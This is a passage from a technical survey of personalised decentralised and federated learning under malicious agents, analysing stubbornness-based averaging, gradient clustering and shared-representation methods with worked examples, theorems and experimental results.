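*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (Ballotta, Como and colleagues, 2022) uses this model as a defence. The honest agents want the average of their starting values, while each malicious agent repeats a fixed value. If the honest agents only average, they all end up at the average of the malicious values, because only the malicious agents never change their values. The paper proves that the best $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Even keeping their starting values can be better for the honest agents than only averaging. With 90 honest and 10 malicious agents, it is better when the noise in the malicious values has a variance more than about 8.8 times that of the honest values.

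A longer paper by Ballotta, Como and colleagues (2022), *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?*, splits the honest agents' error into two parts. One comes from trusting malicious agents and falls as $s$ rises. The other comes from the honest agents' failure to agree and grows with $s$.

### The combined update

An innate opinion has no direct equivalent in training, since a model's starting parameters are arbitrary. Ballotta and colleagues use the agent's locally trained model instead. The agents train it alongside the joint one, so they don't have to finish local training first. In the version called FJ-DGD-2, each agent keeps three sets of parameters:

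$$y_i^{k+1} = y_i^k - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(y_i^k)$$

$$z_i^{k+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,z_j^k - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(z_i^k)$$

$$x_i^{k+1} = s\,y_i^{k+1} + (1-s)\,z_i^{k+1}$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of local training, $z_i$ is the result of ordinary DGD, and $x_i$ is the model that the agent uses. Agents send each other only $z_i$.

A variant called FJ-DGD-1 drops $z_i$ and lets the agents exchange their mixed models:

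$$x_i^{k+1} = s\,y_i^{k+1} + (1-s)\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^k - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(x_i^k)\Big).$$

It needs two thirds of the memory.

### Two steps with a malicious agent

In a variant of the earlier three-agent example, C is malicious and sends 20 in every round. A and B start at 0 and run FJ-DGD-2.

In the first step, A's local model moves from 0 to $\frac12\cdot 2 = 1$. Its joint model moves to $\frac14\cdot 20 + \frac12\cdot 2 = 6$, and 5 of that comes from C's message. With $s=0.1$, A's output is $0.1\cdot 1 + 0.9\cdot 6 = 5.5$. With $s=0.8$, it is $0.8\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 6 = 2$.

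By then B's joint model is 8. In the second step, A's local model moves to 1.5, and its joint model to

$$\tfrac12\cdot 6 + \tfrac14\cdot 8 + \tfrac14\cdot 20 - \tfrac12(6-2) = 8.$$

A's output is now 7.35 with $s=0.1$ and 2.8 with $s=0.8$. The same calculation for B completes the table.

| | A, s = 0.1 | B, s = 0.1 | A, s = 0.8 | B, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
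| After step 2 | 7.35 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| In the long run | 7.9 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

Agents with high stubbornness end up much closer to their own optima of 2 and 6. But like the penalty in Ditto, stubbornness only scales down the attack's effect. If C sends 2,000 instead of 20, A ends up at about 135 even with $s=0.8$.

Stubbornness also does nothing to stop the attack from spreading in FJ-DGD-2. The joint models $z_i$ evolve as if $s$ were zero, so honest agents pass on the attacker's influence in full and dilute it only in their own outputs. In FJ-DGD-1, honest agents pull their models back towards their local ones before sending them, so the attack weakens at every honest agent it passes through. This makes little difference in the example, where A and B end up at 3.1 and 6.6 instead of 3.3 and 6.8. It would matter more for agents several links away from the attacker. However, Ballotta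 and colleagues' proofs and attack experiments all use FJ-DGD-2.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that every agent's loss has curvature between $\mu > 0$ and $L$, so the loss is strongly convex and smooth. This assumption covers logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but not neural networks. The weights $W_{ij}$ that an agent gives out must add up to 1, and so must the weights it receives.

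Without malicious agents, agent $i$'s model converges to

$$\hat x_i = s\,\theta_i^* + (1-s)\,\bar z_i,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ minimises its own training loss and $\bar z_i$ is the model it would get from DGD. The distance to this limit shrinks at every step by at least a factor of about

$$\zeta = \max\{\,|1-\alpha\mu|,\; |1-\alpha L|,\; |\nu-\alpha L|\,\},$$

where $\nu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $W$. The step size has to be small enough to keep $\zeta$ below 1. In the example $\zeta = \frac12$. Stubbornness changes where the models end up, but not this guaranteed speed.

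With malicious agents, the theorem limits how far their messages can differ from what the algorithm prescribes. If the combined size of these deviations never exceeds $\tau$, the distance of all the models, taken together, from their attack-free limits $\hat x_i$ is eventually at most

$$\frac{(1-s)\,\tau}{1-\zeta}.$$

If agents use different values of $s$, the formula uses the smallest. In the example, if C's own optimum is 4, as before, the largest deviation is 20 and the bound is $40(1-s)$, or 8 at $s=0.8$. A and B actually end up only about 1.1 away from their attack-free limits. The bound gets much looser when the loss is nearly flat in some directions. For example, with $\alpha\mu = 0.005$, the factor $1/(1-\zeta)$ is at least 200.

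Ballotta and colleagues consider the limit on messages harmless because honest agents could easily detect and exclude senders of inappropriately large values. But the algorithm doesn't include this check, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes the check could make, such as excluding an honest outlier.

A more serious problem is that $\hat x_i$ is the wrong reference point for resilience. It is the model agent $i$ would have reached if all agents had followed the algorithm, and it includes the influence of the malicious agents' data. The goal in the paper's resilience problem is the common optimum of the honest agents. At $s=1$ the bound is zero, but every agent has trained alone and may be far from that optimum.

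The theorem cannot show a gain over local training either. It concerns training losses and has no term for sample size, so the bound includes no benefit from collaboration that could outweigh the attack and, on its own, is always best at $s=1$.

### Experiments on personalisation

The experiments on personalisation had no malicious agents. In the main experiment, ten agents in a ring each had 450 training samples and 50 test samples from their own distribution. As $s$ rose, local accuracy improved and global accuracy fell. At $s=0.75$ both variants reached a mean local accuracy of 93%, compared with 92.6% for local training.

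That gap of 0.4 points is about two of the 500 test samples. Plain DGD had scored 97.4% on the same kind of task in the comparison with exact diffusion, so results evidently vary between set-ups by far more than this. The lowest local accuracy of any agent is somewhat better evidence for collaboration, since it was worse with local training than with any stubbornness setting. But each agent had only 50 test samples, so this measure is noisy too.

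The advantage in global accuracy was clearer. On other agents' data, both variants did much better than local training. FJ-DGD-2's mean global accuracy was 6% to 16% higher than FJ-DGD-1's.

A second experiment varied how much the agents' labelling rules differed. Ten agents, each with four neighbours and 500 training samples, learned to separate points in a plane. When the rules were similar, DGD and the stubborn variants learned similar models. As the rules diverged, DGD's local accuracy fell and some agents got low scores, while local training was almost unaffected. At $s=0.5$, both stubborn variants had significantly higher local accuracy than DGD and higher global accuracy than local training.

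### Experiments with malicious agents

For the attack tests, Ballotta and colleagues placed 100 agents at random in a unit square and linked those within 0.25 of each other. Each agent had 443 training images of handwritten digits and trained a logistic classifier. In one dataset the agents had all ten digits, and in the other two they lacked two or five random digits.

Without attackers, DGD had the highest global accuracy, followed by FJ-DGD-2 with $s=0.5$ and then local training. Ten randomly chosen agents then became malicious. They trained normally but added Gaussian noise to every model they sent. The noise variance increased with each parameter's size, up to 5 in the first dataset and 3 in the others.

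- When agents had all ten digits, an intermediate $s$ gave the best accuracy after 300 steps, and even a small $s$ helped a lot.
- When two digits were missing, DGD's global loss kept rising. With $s=0.25$ it rose at first but began to fall after about 100 steps, and the accuracy was well above that of both DGD and local training after 300 steps.
- With five digits missing, $s=0.25$ had an even larger advantage after 1,000 steps, while 0.5 and 0.75 were only slightly better than local training.

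The runs of 1,000 steps needed early stopping because several agents overfitted under attack. With two digits missing, $s=0.25$ still did better than both alternatives, and some agents exceeded 80% global accuracy.

The paper claims an improvement in accuracy over DGD of "up to 78%" with over 10% malicious agents on a sparse network, but does not specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. A gain of 78 points would require DGD's accuracy to be 22% or lower, even if the stubborn agents made no mistakes. A relative gain of 78% could be a rise from 45% to 80%, for example. The relative reading seems more likely, since the paper treats 80% as a particularly good result and describes DGD's accuracy under attack only as "suboptimal". The figure of over 10% is the ratio of malicious to honest agents, 10 to 90, so exactly 10% of all agents are malicious.

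This attack is mild because its noise has no preferred direction and partly cancels out across agents and rounds, while a coordinated attack would push in the same direction every time. The noise also doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

More importantly for personalisation, these tests compared the methods by global accuracy. An agent that has never seen five of the ten digits can classify at most about half of the global test set correctly, so local training was bound to do badly. For the dataset with two digits missing, Ballotta and colleagues also plotted the loss and test accuracy on the agents' own data, but only for DGD and for $s=0.25$. Because that comparison left out local training, the results do not show whether collaborating under attack gives an agent a better model for its own data than training alone.

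### Where the two aims diverge

Personalisation and resilience can both call for less reliance on others, as the affinity argument says. But personalisation weighs each agent's own loss against the total, whereas the goal of resilience, as Ballotta and colleagues define it, is the honest agents' common optimum. Stubbornness reduces malicious agents' influence on an agent, but it also moves the agent away from that optimum.

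The three-agent example shows when this matters. Suppose the honest optima are $4-\delta$ and $4+\delta$, which always average 4, and C still sends 20. Each honest agent has only a noisy estimate of its own optimum, with variance 20. For each target, the table gives the value of $s$ that minimises the expected squared error averaged over A and B.

| Distance δ from the average | Best s for the common optimum | Best s for each agent's own optimum |
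|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.87 |

The two aims agree exactly when the honest agents are alike, in which case personalisation is unnecessary. As the agents become more different, an agent should become more stubborn if it is learning its own model and less stubborn if it is learning the shared one. At $\delta=10$, the best setting for a shared model is no stubbornness, even under attack.

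A 2022 theorem by Ballotta and colleagues points to the same conclusion. It concerns outliers that follow the algorithm but have noisy starting values, and measures error by how far the agents end up from the average without that noise. Plain averaging has a smaller error than the Friedkin–Johnsen update with any $s>0$. Yet unusual data are a main reason for an agent to want a personal model, so the same mechanism can serve both personalisation and resilience, but generally not with a single setting.

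### How the network limits the defence

To use a trimmed mean on a network, an agent needs to know the maximum number of its neighbours that could be malicious, so that it knows how many values to drop. It also needs enough neighbours that useful values remain.

The usual condition on the network is $r$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. The standard guarantee for tolerating $F$ malicious neighbours per agent requires $r = 2F+1$. A ring of ten agents is only 1-robust, so it does not meet this requirement even for $F = 1$.

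Stubbornness does not require dense links or a known number of attackers, but it does not protect against arbitrary messages. If A and B use the median of the three values instead of the average, they end up at 4.7 and 6 whether C sends 20 or 2,000.

In 2022, Ballotta and colleagues showed in simulations that stubbornness can outperform trimming. In the shorter paper, this advantage appeared where the network was not robust enough for trimming. The 2025 experiments compare FJ-DGD-2 only with DGD and local training. A trimmed mean might have worked for many of the agents in these experiments. The average agent had about 15 neighbours, of whom one or two were malicious, although an agent in a corner of the square had only about five neighbours.

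The honest agents also need to stay connected to each other. Ye and colleagues point out that honest agents cannot train a common model if they can only reach one another through malicious ones. They also discuss self-centred clipping, a rule that moves any received model that is too far from the agent's own to within a fixed distance of it. Clipping would limit how far each message can move an agent's model, which stubbornness does not do, but Ballotta and colleagues did not study the two together.

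Resilience depends on where the links are as well as how many there are. In numerical tests, Ballotta and colleagues found that honest agents resisted attackers better on well-connected networks in which all agents had similar numbers of links. They attribute this to attackers' ability to use highly connected areas to spread damage quickly.

The network can also produce personalisation by itself. *Data-Topology Compatibility Enables Personalization in Decentralized Learning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in equivalent positions, meaning that they could swap places without changing the pattern of links. If such agents also have similar losses, their models settle into nearly the same distribution, even without a direct link between them, while agents in other positions keep different models. Xu and colleagues prove conditions under which the average risk is lower than with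 either local training or the best shared model. In simulations with 14 agents in four groups, both advantages held in all 120 variations tested. The theory allows small departures from a perfect match between data and network, but it does not cover malicious agents, whose departures could be large.

### Choosing the stubbornness

Ballotta and colleagues list the choice of $s$ as the main limitation of their work. They tested only cases where all agents share one value, but real agents may need to set their own. How an agent should choose its value is an open question, especially under attack, when a poor choice can reduce resilience. They suggest adjusting $s$ according to how much an agent differs from its neighbours.

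*Distributed Variance Consensus with Application to Personalized Learning* (Deplano, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for a setting without attackers, using the variance across agents to set the degree of personalisation. In tests on handwritten digits, this worked better than training without personalisation. Malicious agents could exploit such a rule by reporting extreme values to raise the estimated variance. Honest agents would then fall back on local training and lose the benefit of collaboration.

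A practical advantage of FJ-DGD-2 is that its local and joint models do not depend on $s$, so an agent can choose the mix on held-out data after training, as with the collaboration weight. But attackers may have made the joint model useless by then, leaving the agent with only local training.

Ballotta and colleagues also propose using their algorithm as a temporary defence. Agents would collaborate only partially while slower security methods identify the attackers, then switch to a standard algorithm to restore full collaboration. However, agents that want personal models would still need some stubbornness after all the attackers were gone.

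## Guarantees when agents fall into groups

Stubbornness reduces an agent's reliance on all its neighbours equally. An agent could gain more by learning fully from the agents that share its optimum and ignoring the rest. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that agents can do this under attack if every honest agent belongs to a group with a common optimum. The agents don't need to know the groups in advance.

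Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, had already studied groups and malicious agents together. In their method, agents first train alone, the server sorts their models into groups, and each group trains its own model with a robust aggregation rule. Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, point out that this method never corrects a sorting mistake. Werner and colleagues instead let agents look for their peers again in every round.

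### How grouping by loss can fail

Mansour and colleagues group agents by loss, but Werner and colleagues show that the outcome can depend on where the models start. Suppose two agents have the losses $(x+0.5)^2$ and $(x-0.5)^2$. Their optima are −0.5 and 0.5, so they belong in different groups. One group's model starts at −1.5 and the other's at 0. The agents' losses are 1 and 4 at −1.5, but 0.25 each at 0, so both agents choose the model at 0. Their gradients there are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the model never moves and the two agents stay in the same group.

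The agents can be told apart by their gradients at 0, which is why Werner and colleagues group agents by gradient. This works only if all the gradients are computed at the same model. Every agent's gradient is zero at its own optimum, so if each agent reported the gradient at its own model, the agents would all look alike by the end of training.

### Averaging only what is nearby

The core of the method is a procedure called Threshold-Clustering. An agent uses it to estimate the centre of its group from the $n$ reports it has:

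1. It starts with a guess $v$ for the centre and a radius $\tau$.
2. It keeps every report within $\tau$ of $v$ and replaces every other report with $v$.
3. It averages all $n$ values, and the result becomes the new $v$.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.

Suppose an agent's own group reports −1, 0 and 1, another group reports 9, 10 and 11, and an attacker reports 3. With a radius of 3.5 and a starting centre of 0, the agent keeps −1, 0, 1 and 3 and replaces the other three reports with the current centre, 0. The new centre is 3/7, or 0.43. The next two steps give 0.61 and 0.69, and the centre settles at 0.75, the average of the four reports within the radius. The other group only slows this down, because the values that replace its reports pull the average towards the current centre. The centre therefore moves in smaller steps when fewer reports are within the radius.

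An attacker that reports 100 would have no effect, because the agent would replace that report too. The most harmful report is 3.5, at the edge of the range the agent keeps, and it moves the centre to 0.875.

Even this can cancel the benefit of collaboration. If the group's true mean is 0, its three members have an average squared error of 0.67 when they rely on their own reports. The centre's squared error rises from 0.56 to 0.77 when the attacker moves from 3 to 3.5.

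### Finding peers in every round

The full algorithm, Federated-Clustering, applies this procedure to gradients. One round for agent $i$ goes as follows:

1. It collects every other agent's gradient at its model $\theta_i$, as in the tuned mix of Allouah and colleagues. Each agent uses a random batch of its data.
2. It runs Threshold-Clustering on all the gradients, with its own gradient as the starting centre.
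3. It takes a gradient step using the centre it has found.

The robust rule in the tuned mix estimates the average gradient of all honest agents, while Threshold-Clustering estimates the average gradient of the agent's own group. An agent using Threshold-Clustering therefore needs no collaboration weight.

In the two-agent example, each agent now sees gradients of 1 and −1 at the model 0. With any radius below 2, it ignores the other agent's gradient and moves towards its own optimum.

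### The error bound

Werner and colleagues first analyse Threshold-Clustering on its own. They assume that honest agents in the same group draw their reports independently from one distribution, with mean $\mu_i$ for agent $i$'s group. After enough steps, the centre $v$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|v-\mu_i\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n_i} + \beta_i\sigma\Delta + \frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides constant factors and

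- $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of an honest report around its group's mean,
- $n_i$ is the number of agents in agent $i$'s group,
- $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the means of two groups,
- $\beta_i$ is the malicious share of all agents, as agent $i$ sees them.

The term $\sigma^2/n_i$ is the error that would remain if the agent knew which agents were its peers and averaged their reports. Having to find them adds $\sigma^3/\Delta$ to the error, a term that shrinks as the groups move apart. Attackers add a further $\beta_i\sigma\Delta$.

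Attackers do more damage when the groups are further apart, because the theorem sets $\tau^2$ to the order of $\delta_i\sigma\Delta$, where $\delta_i = n_i/n$ is the group's share of all agents. A larger $\Delta$ means a larger radius, so attackers can sit further out without being ignored. But $\Delta$ only has to be a lower limit on the separation, so an agent can use a smaller value to set its radius. If groups are 20 apart, for example, it can use 10.

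The agent can't make $\Delta$ arbitrarily small, because the theorem requires $\Delta$ to be at least of order $\sigma/\delta_i$. If $\Delta$ were smaller, the radius would be less than $\sigma$ and the agent would ignore many of its own peers.

A weak point of the proof is that it treats a sum as a constant, although the sum can be as large as $2/\delta_i$. Keeping track of this factor seems to leave the other two terms unchanged but to raise the term for finding peers to $\sigma^3/(\delta_i\Delta)$. For a group with 2% of the agents, that makes the term 50 times as large.

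Werner and colleagues also prove that, even without attackers, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\Delta^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_i}.$$

The argument again relies on two situations that look the same. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half of all reports are 0 and half are 10. Group A could always report 0 and group B always 10, or each group could report the other's number a tenth of the time. Group A's mean is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so any estimate of it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

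At $\Delta = 10\sigma$, the stated error from finding peers is $0.1\sigma^2$, compared with $0.01\sigma^2$ in the lower bound. The lower bound has no term for attackers, so a better algorithm might reduce the damage they can do.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

For training, Werner and colleagues replace the assumption of identical distributions with two conditions on gradients. Let $\bar g_i(\theta)$ be the average gradient over agent $i$'s group. Every member must satisfy

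$$\|g_i(\theta)-\bar g_i(\theta)\|^2 \le A^2\|\bar g_i(\theta)\|^2,$$

which forces all members' gradients to vanish wherever the group's average does. Any agent $j$ from another group must satisfy

$$\|g_i(\theta)-g_j(\theta)\|^2 \ge \Delta^2 - D^2\|g_i(\theta)\|^2,$$

so close to agent $i$'s optimum its gradient has to be clearly different. The losses must be smooth but can be non-convex. If they are also strongly convex, both conditions hold whenever members of a group share an optimum and different groups have different ones.

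If $\Delta$ is large enough, $\beta_i$ is small compared with $\delta_i$ and the batches are large enough, then after $T$ rounds

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\|g_i(\theta_i^{t-1})\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\max(1,A^2)}{T}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta}+\beta_i\sigma\Delta\Big)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of a gradient computed on a single sample.

This guarantee applies to agent $i$'s own loss rather than the honest agents' average, and the bound goes to zero despite the attackers. The batch size must grow in proportion to $T$. Larger batches make the gradients less noisy, so the agent can use a smaller radius, which reduces the attackers' influence. Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar exception for a shared model when all honest agents have the same optimum.

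The guarantee requires a lot of data. To halve the bound, an agent needs four times as many rounds with batches four times as large, so 16 times as many samples in total. The theorem also allows an agent to use its whole dataset in every round, which removes the noise, but the result then applies to the loss on the agent's training samples. With few samples, the minimum of that loss differs from agent to agent even if their data come from the same distribution, so the assumption of a common optimum fails.

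### Why small groups are the least protected

Theorems about a shared model usually require malicious agents to be fewer than half of all agents. Here the malicious share has to be small relative to the agent's own group. At the smallest separation the theorem allows, $\Delta = \sigma/\delta_i$, the attackers' term becomes

$$\beta_i\sigma\Delta = \frac{\beta_i}{\delta_i}\,\sigma^2,$$

which is $\sigma^2$ times the number of malicious agents divided by the size of the group. An agent that relies on its own report alone has an expected squared error of up to $\sigma^2$. Constants aside, 5 malicious agents among 100 add $0.1\sigma^2$ for a group of 50, $0.5\sigma^2$ for a group of 10 and $\sigma^2$ for a group of 5, at which point collaboration no longer pays. An honest agent whose optimum nobody shares is a group of one, and the theorem offers it nothing if there are any attackers to speak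 of.

Tao and colleagues reached a similar condition by a different route. Their agents choose a group by loss, and the server combines each group's gradients with a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. Malicious agents can claim to belong to any group, so the proof allows for all of them joining the smallest one. If the smallest group has a share $p$ of all agents and the malicious share is $\alpha$, the theorems require

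$$\frac{4\alpha}{p} < \frac12,$$

or $\alpha < p/8$. If the smallest group has 10% of the agents, fewer than 1.25% can be malicious.

The theorems assume strongly convex losses and models that start close to the right optima. The two-agent example violates the second condition because its models start 1 and 0.5 away from the optima, and they would have to start within 0.25.

In simulated regression problems with 5% malicious agents, both versions of the algorithm generally did better than plain averaging within groups. The theory allows 5% with two groups, but not with the 5, 10 or 15 groups in the other tests. These tests were also fairly favourable to small groups, because all groups were equally large and malicious agents chose a group by its loss instead of all targeting one.

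Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, explain why some such condition is hard to avoid. Once attackers are as numerous as a group, they can imitate a group of that size, and nobody can tell from the reports which one is real. Suppose three honest groups make up 60%, 20% and 5% of the reports and attackers the other 15%. The attackers can form three fake groups of 5%. A server that wants a good estimate for every honest group must then list at least six candidates, and in general at least

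$$k + \frac{\varepsilon}{\min_i w_i}$$

of them, where $k$ is the number of honest groups, $w_i$ is group $i$'s share of the reports and $\varepsilon$ is the attackers' share.

A list may be good enough for personalisation, because each agent can compare the candidates with its own data. Dmitriev and colleagues give an algorithm whose list is close to the minimum length. For well-separated groups with normally distributed reports of variance 1 in every direction, the list contains an estimate of each group's mean with an error of order

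$$\sqrt{\log\frac{\varepsilon+w_i}{w_i}}$$

at most. With 15% attackers and constants aside, this is about 1.2 for a group with 5% of the reports and 1.7 for one with 1%. A single report with 100 parameters is typically 10 away from its mean, so even members of an outnumbered group could gain a lot if they picked the right candidate. However, the number of reports that the algorithm needs grows steeply with the number of parameters.

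Federated-Clustering avoids the list by starting from the agent's own gradient. In effect, the agent chooses a candidate before looking at the others. Attackers who send gradients close to the agent's own can still mislead it.

### When groups lie close together

Smaller groups also have to be further away from everyone else, because $\Delta$ must be at least of order $\sigma/\delta_i$. This is about $4\sigma$ for a group with a quarter of the agents and about $50\sigma$ for a group with 2%.

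Honest agents from a nearby group can do the same damage as attackers. Suppose the other group in the earlier example reports 2, 3 and 4, and there is no attacker. With the radius still at 3.5, the centre moves from 0 to 0.83, which brings all six reports within the radius. The centre then settles at 1.5, the average of all six, so the agent ends up with a model shared by both groups.

Shrinking the radius also has a drawback. With a radius of 1.1, the agent that reports 1 starts its centre at 1 and averages the reports 0, 1 and 2. Its centre stays at 1, so it gains nothing over working alone.

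An agent would have to know $\sigma$, $\Delta$ and the size of its group to choose the radius well. In their main experiments, Werner and colleagues used the 20th percentile of the distances from the centre. This suits groups that each contain 25% of the agents. If a group contained only 5%, an agent in it using this rule would include three outsiders in its average for every peer.

Separation is still a problem for newer methods. *Robust Clustered Federated Learning for Heterogeneous High-dimensional Data* (2025) acknowledges that its assumption about the distance between groups may be too restrictive, and its method needs to know the number of groups in advance. "Robust" in the title refers to robustness to heavy-tailed noise, meaning honest data with occasional extreme values.

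### The experiments of 2023

Werner and colleagues divided the MNIST images of handwritten digits among 300 agents in four equal groups. In the rotation task, each group saw the images turned by a different multiple of 90 degrees. In the private-label task, the groups used different labels for the same digits, like the two hospitals with different standards for hypertension. Neither task included attackers. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

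| Method | Rotation | Private labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 46.6 | 22.2 |
| Grouping by loss | 54.6 | 65.4 |
| Ditto | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Local training | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Federated-Clustering | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| Training with known groups | 84.7 | 85.1 |

Federated-Clustering was the only method to beat local training without being given the groups. But it achieved only about 30% of the possible gain over local training in the rotation task and 18% in the other task. Part of the shortfall may be because Werner and colleagues split the agents at random into 16 subgroups in each iteration to save computation, so an agent had only about four peers to find at a time.

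The comparison is unfair to Ditto. Werner and colleagues fixed its pull strength at 1 because tuning set it to zero, which makes Ditto the same as local training. A tuned version would have matched local training's 71.3% and 75.2%.

On the CIFAR-10 images, with four groups of five agents and private labels, Federated-Clustering again did better than local training.

In one further experiment, Werner and colleagues did include attackers. They added 50 malicious agents to each of the four groups of 50 honest agents in the private-label task. The malicious agents sent either very large gradients or gradients with the opposite sign. Federated-Clustering reached high accuracy under both attacks, while the accuracy of a shared model trained with plain averaging fell sharply.

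This is a good result with half of the agents malicious, and it goes beyond the theorem, since each group had only 12.5% of all agents. However, very large gradients, like the report of 100 in the example, are the easiest attack for this method to resist. The experiment did not include gradients just inside the radius, which the paper identifies as the most harmful. It also did not compare Federated-Clustering with local training, so it does not show whether the honest agents still gained from collaborating.

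### Communication, privacy and later work

With 300 agents, a full round of Federated-Clustering requires sending 89,700 models and as many gradients. The agents also reveal their models and gradients to one another, including any malicious ones. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that this compromises privacy and leave stronger protection to future work.

A variant called Momentum-Clustering needs fewer resources. Each agent sends a server its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, and the server runs Threshold-Clustering once for everyone. This takes one message per agent and has no minimum batch size. But the attackers' contribution to the bound falls only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

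The lower-overhead version also brings back the problem of comparing gradients from different models. Its theorem assumes that the expected momenta of different groups stay at least $\Delta$ apart in every round. But if training succeeds, all agents' gradients and momenta approach zero, so the assumption must eventually fail.

*EBS-CFL* (2025) hides each agent's gradient and group membership from the server. The server can still combine gradients by group and filter out malicious ones based on their direction.

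Other recent work proves that collaboration helps if agents can already recognise their peers. In *Communication-Constrained Private Decentralized Online Personalized Mean Estimation* (2025), each agent estimates its mean from data that keep arriving, and agents in the same unknown class have the same mean. They learn faster together than alone, even with some limits on what they reveal. But the proof relies on an oracle, an idealised rule that decides which agents belong together, and an attacker would try to fool such a rule.

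*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) considers attackers on a network without a server. Agents keep links only to neighbours they trust, and the links change during training. Two of the paper's convergence theorems assume that perfect screening has already divided the network into separate groups of compatible agents. These theorems therefore do not cover an attacker who passes for a compatible agent, and the paper does not aim to prove that agents identify the attackers exactly.

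## Guarantees when agents share features but keep their own output layer

Federated-Clustering helps an agent only if other agents have the same optimum. But agents with different optima may still need the same features. For example, two hospitals may apply different standards when they diagnose a disease from scans, but both need a model that recognises the same tissues.

In the designs below, a shared representation $\phi_w$, with parameters $w$, turns an input $x$ into a short list of features. Each agent $i$ has a private output layer, or head, $h_i$, which turns these features into the prediction $h_i\phi_w(x)$. Agents send the server only their updates to $w$, and the server combines them with a robust aggregation rule.

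Sharing features can greatly reduce the data each agent needs when there are no attackers. Collins, Hassani and colleagues introduced FedRep in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) and analysed it for linear regression. An agent that works alone needs on the order of $d$ samples, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With a common representation, each of $n$ agents needs only on the order of $d/n + \log n$. For 1,000 inputs and 100 agents, that is about 15 samples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and a factor for the precision required.

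### How private heads absorb differences

Suppose agents A and B each receive two uncorrelated inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with mean 0 and variance 1. A's outcome is $2(x_1+x_2)$ and B's is $-(x_1+x_2)$, so the same feature determines both, with opposite signs. The shared representation is $\phi_w(x) = x_1 + w x_2$, and the right value of $w$ is 1.

In each round, both agents receive $w$. Each finds the head that minimises its own expected loss, which is half the expected squared error, and then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to $w$. The last column gives the variance of the two gradients.

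| $w$ | A's head | B's head | A's gradient | B's gradient | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | −4 | −1 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | −1.2 | −1.92 | −0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | −1.05 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heads have opposite signs, yet both agents' gradient steps increase $w$, and both gradients vanish at $w=1$. The honest agents' gradients no longer differ there, so an attacker cannot disguise a malicious gradient as ordinary disagreement between them.

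If both agents instead shared a single linear model, its best coefficients would be 0.5 and 0.5, halfway between A's and B's. At that point the agents' gradients are $(-1.5,-1.5)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$. Their spread is 4.5, and further training does not remove it. A rule with robustness coefficient κ can therefore keep making a squared error of up to $4.5\kappa$.

With private heads, the spread in this example is always 0.36 times the squared average gradient. It therefore meets the condition under which Karimireddy and colleagues ruled out a lasting error from a small enough minority of attackers. Private heads can make this condition hold even when agents need separate models.

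### When every agent can fit its own data

Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Personalized Federated Learning*, turned this idea into a guarantee against malicious agents. (The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.) They call a problem "overpersonalised" if a single $w^*$ lets every honest agent reach the lowest loss that it could reach with any parameters at all:

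$$\min_{h}\mathcal{L}_i(w^*,h) = \min_{w,h}\mathcal{L}_i(w,h)\quad\text{for every honest agent } i.$$

Making every parameter private always meets this condition, but that is just local training. The useful splits leave a substantial part of the model shared, and Mishchenko and colleagues leave how to find them to future work. They do note that if the gradients for $w$ are close to zero, the shared part will not learn anything, so the private part is probably too large. They know of no equally simple sign that the private part is too small.

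Agents can keep a layer other than the last one private. Hospitals with different diagnostic standards need their own last layers. Hospitals with different scanners can share the later layers but may need their own first layers to adjust for contrast and brightness.

In each round of their algorithm, an agent fits its private part from scratch and sends the gradient for $w$. It does not need to store anything between rounds, which suits phones that may take part only once. Let $F_i(w)$ be this gradient for agent $i$ and $F(w)$ its average over the honest agents. The theorem on malicious agents uses two constants, $\mu$ and $\ell$:

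$$\langle F_i(w), w-w^*\rangle \ge \mu\|w-w^*\|^2, \qquad \underset{i\in\mathcal{H}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\|F_i(w)\|^2-\|F(w)\|^2 \le \ell\,\langle F(w), w-w^*\rangle.$$

The condition with $\mu$ means that a step against the gradient always leads towards $w^*$. The condition with $\ell$ means that the honest agents' disagreement fades as $w$ approaches $w^*$. If the agents fit their private parts exactly and use all their data, and there are many honest agents, the theorem requires roughly

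$$\frac fn \le \frac{\mu}{2c\,\ell},$$

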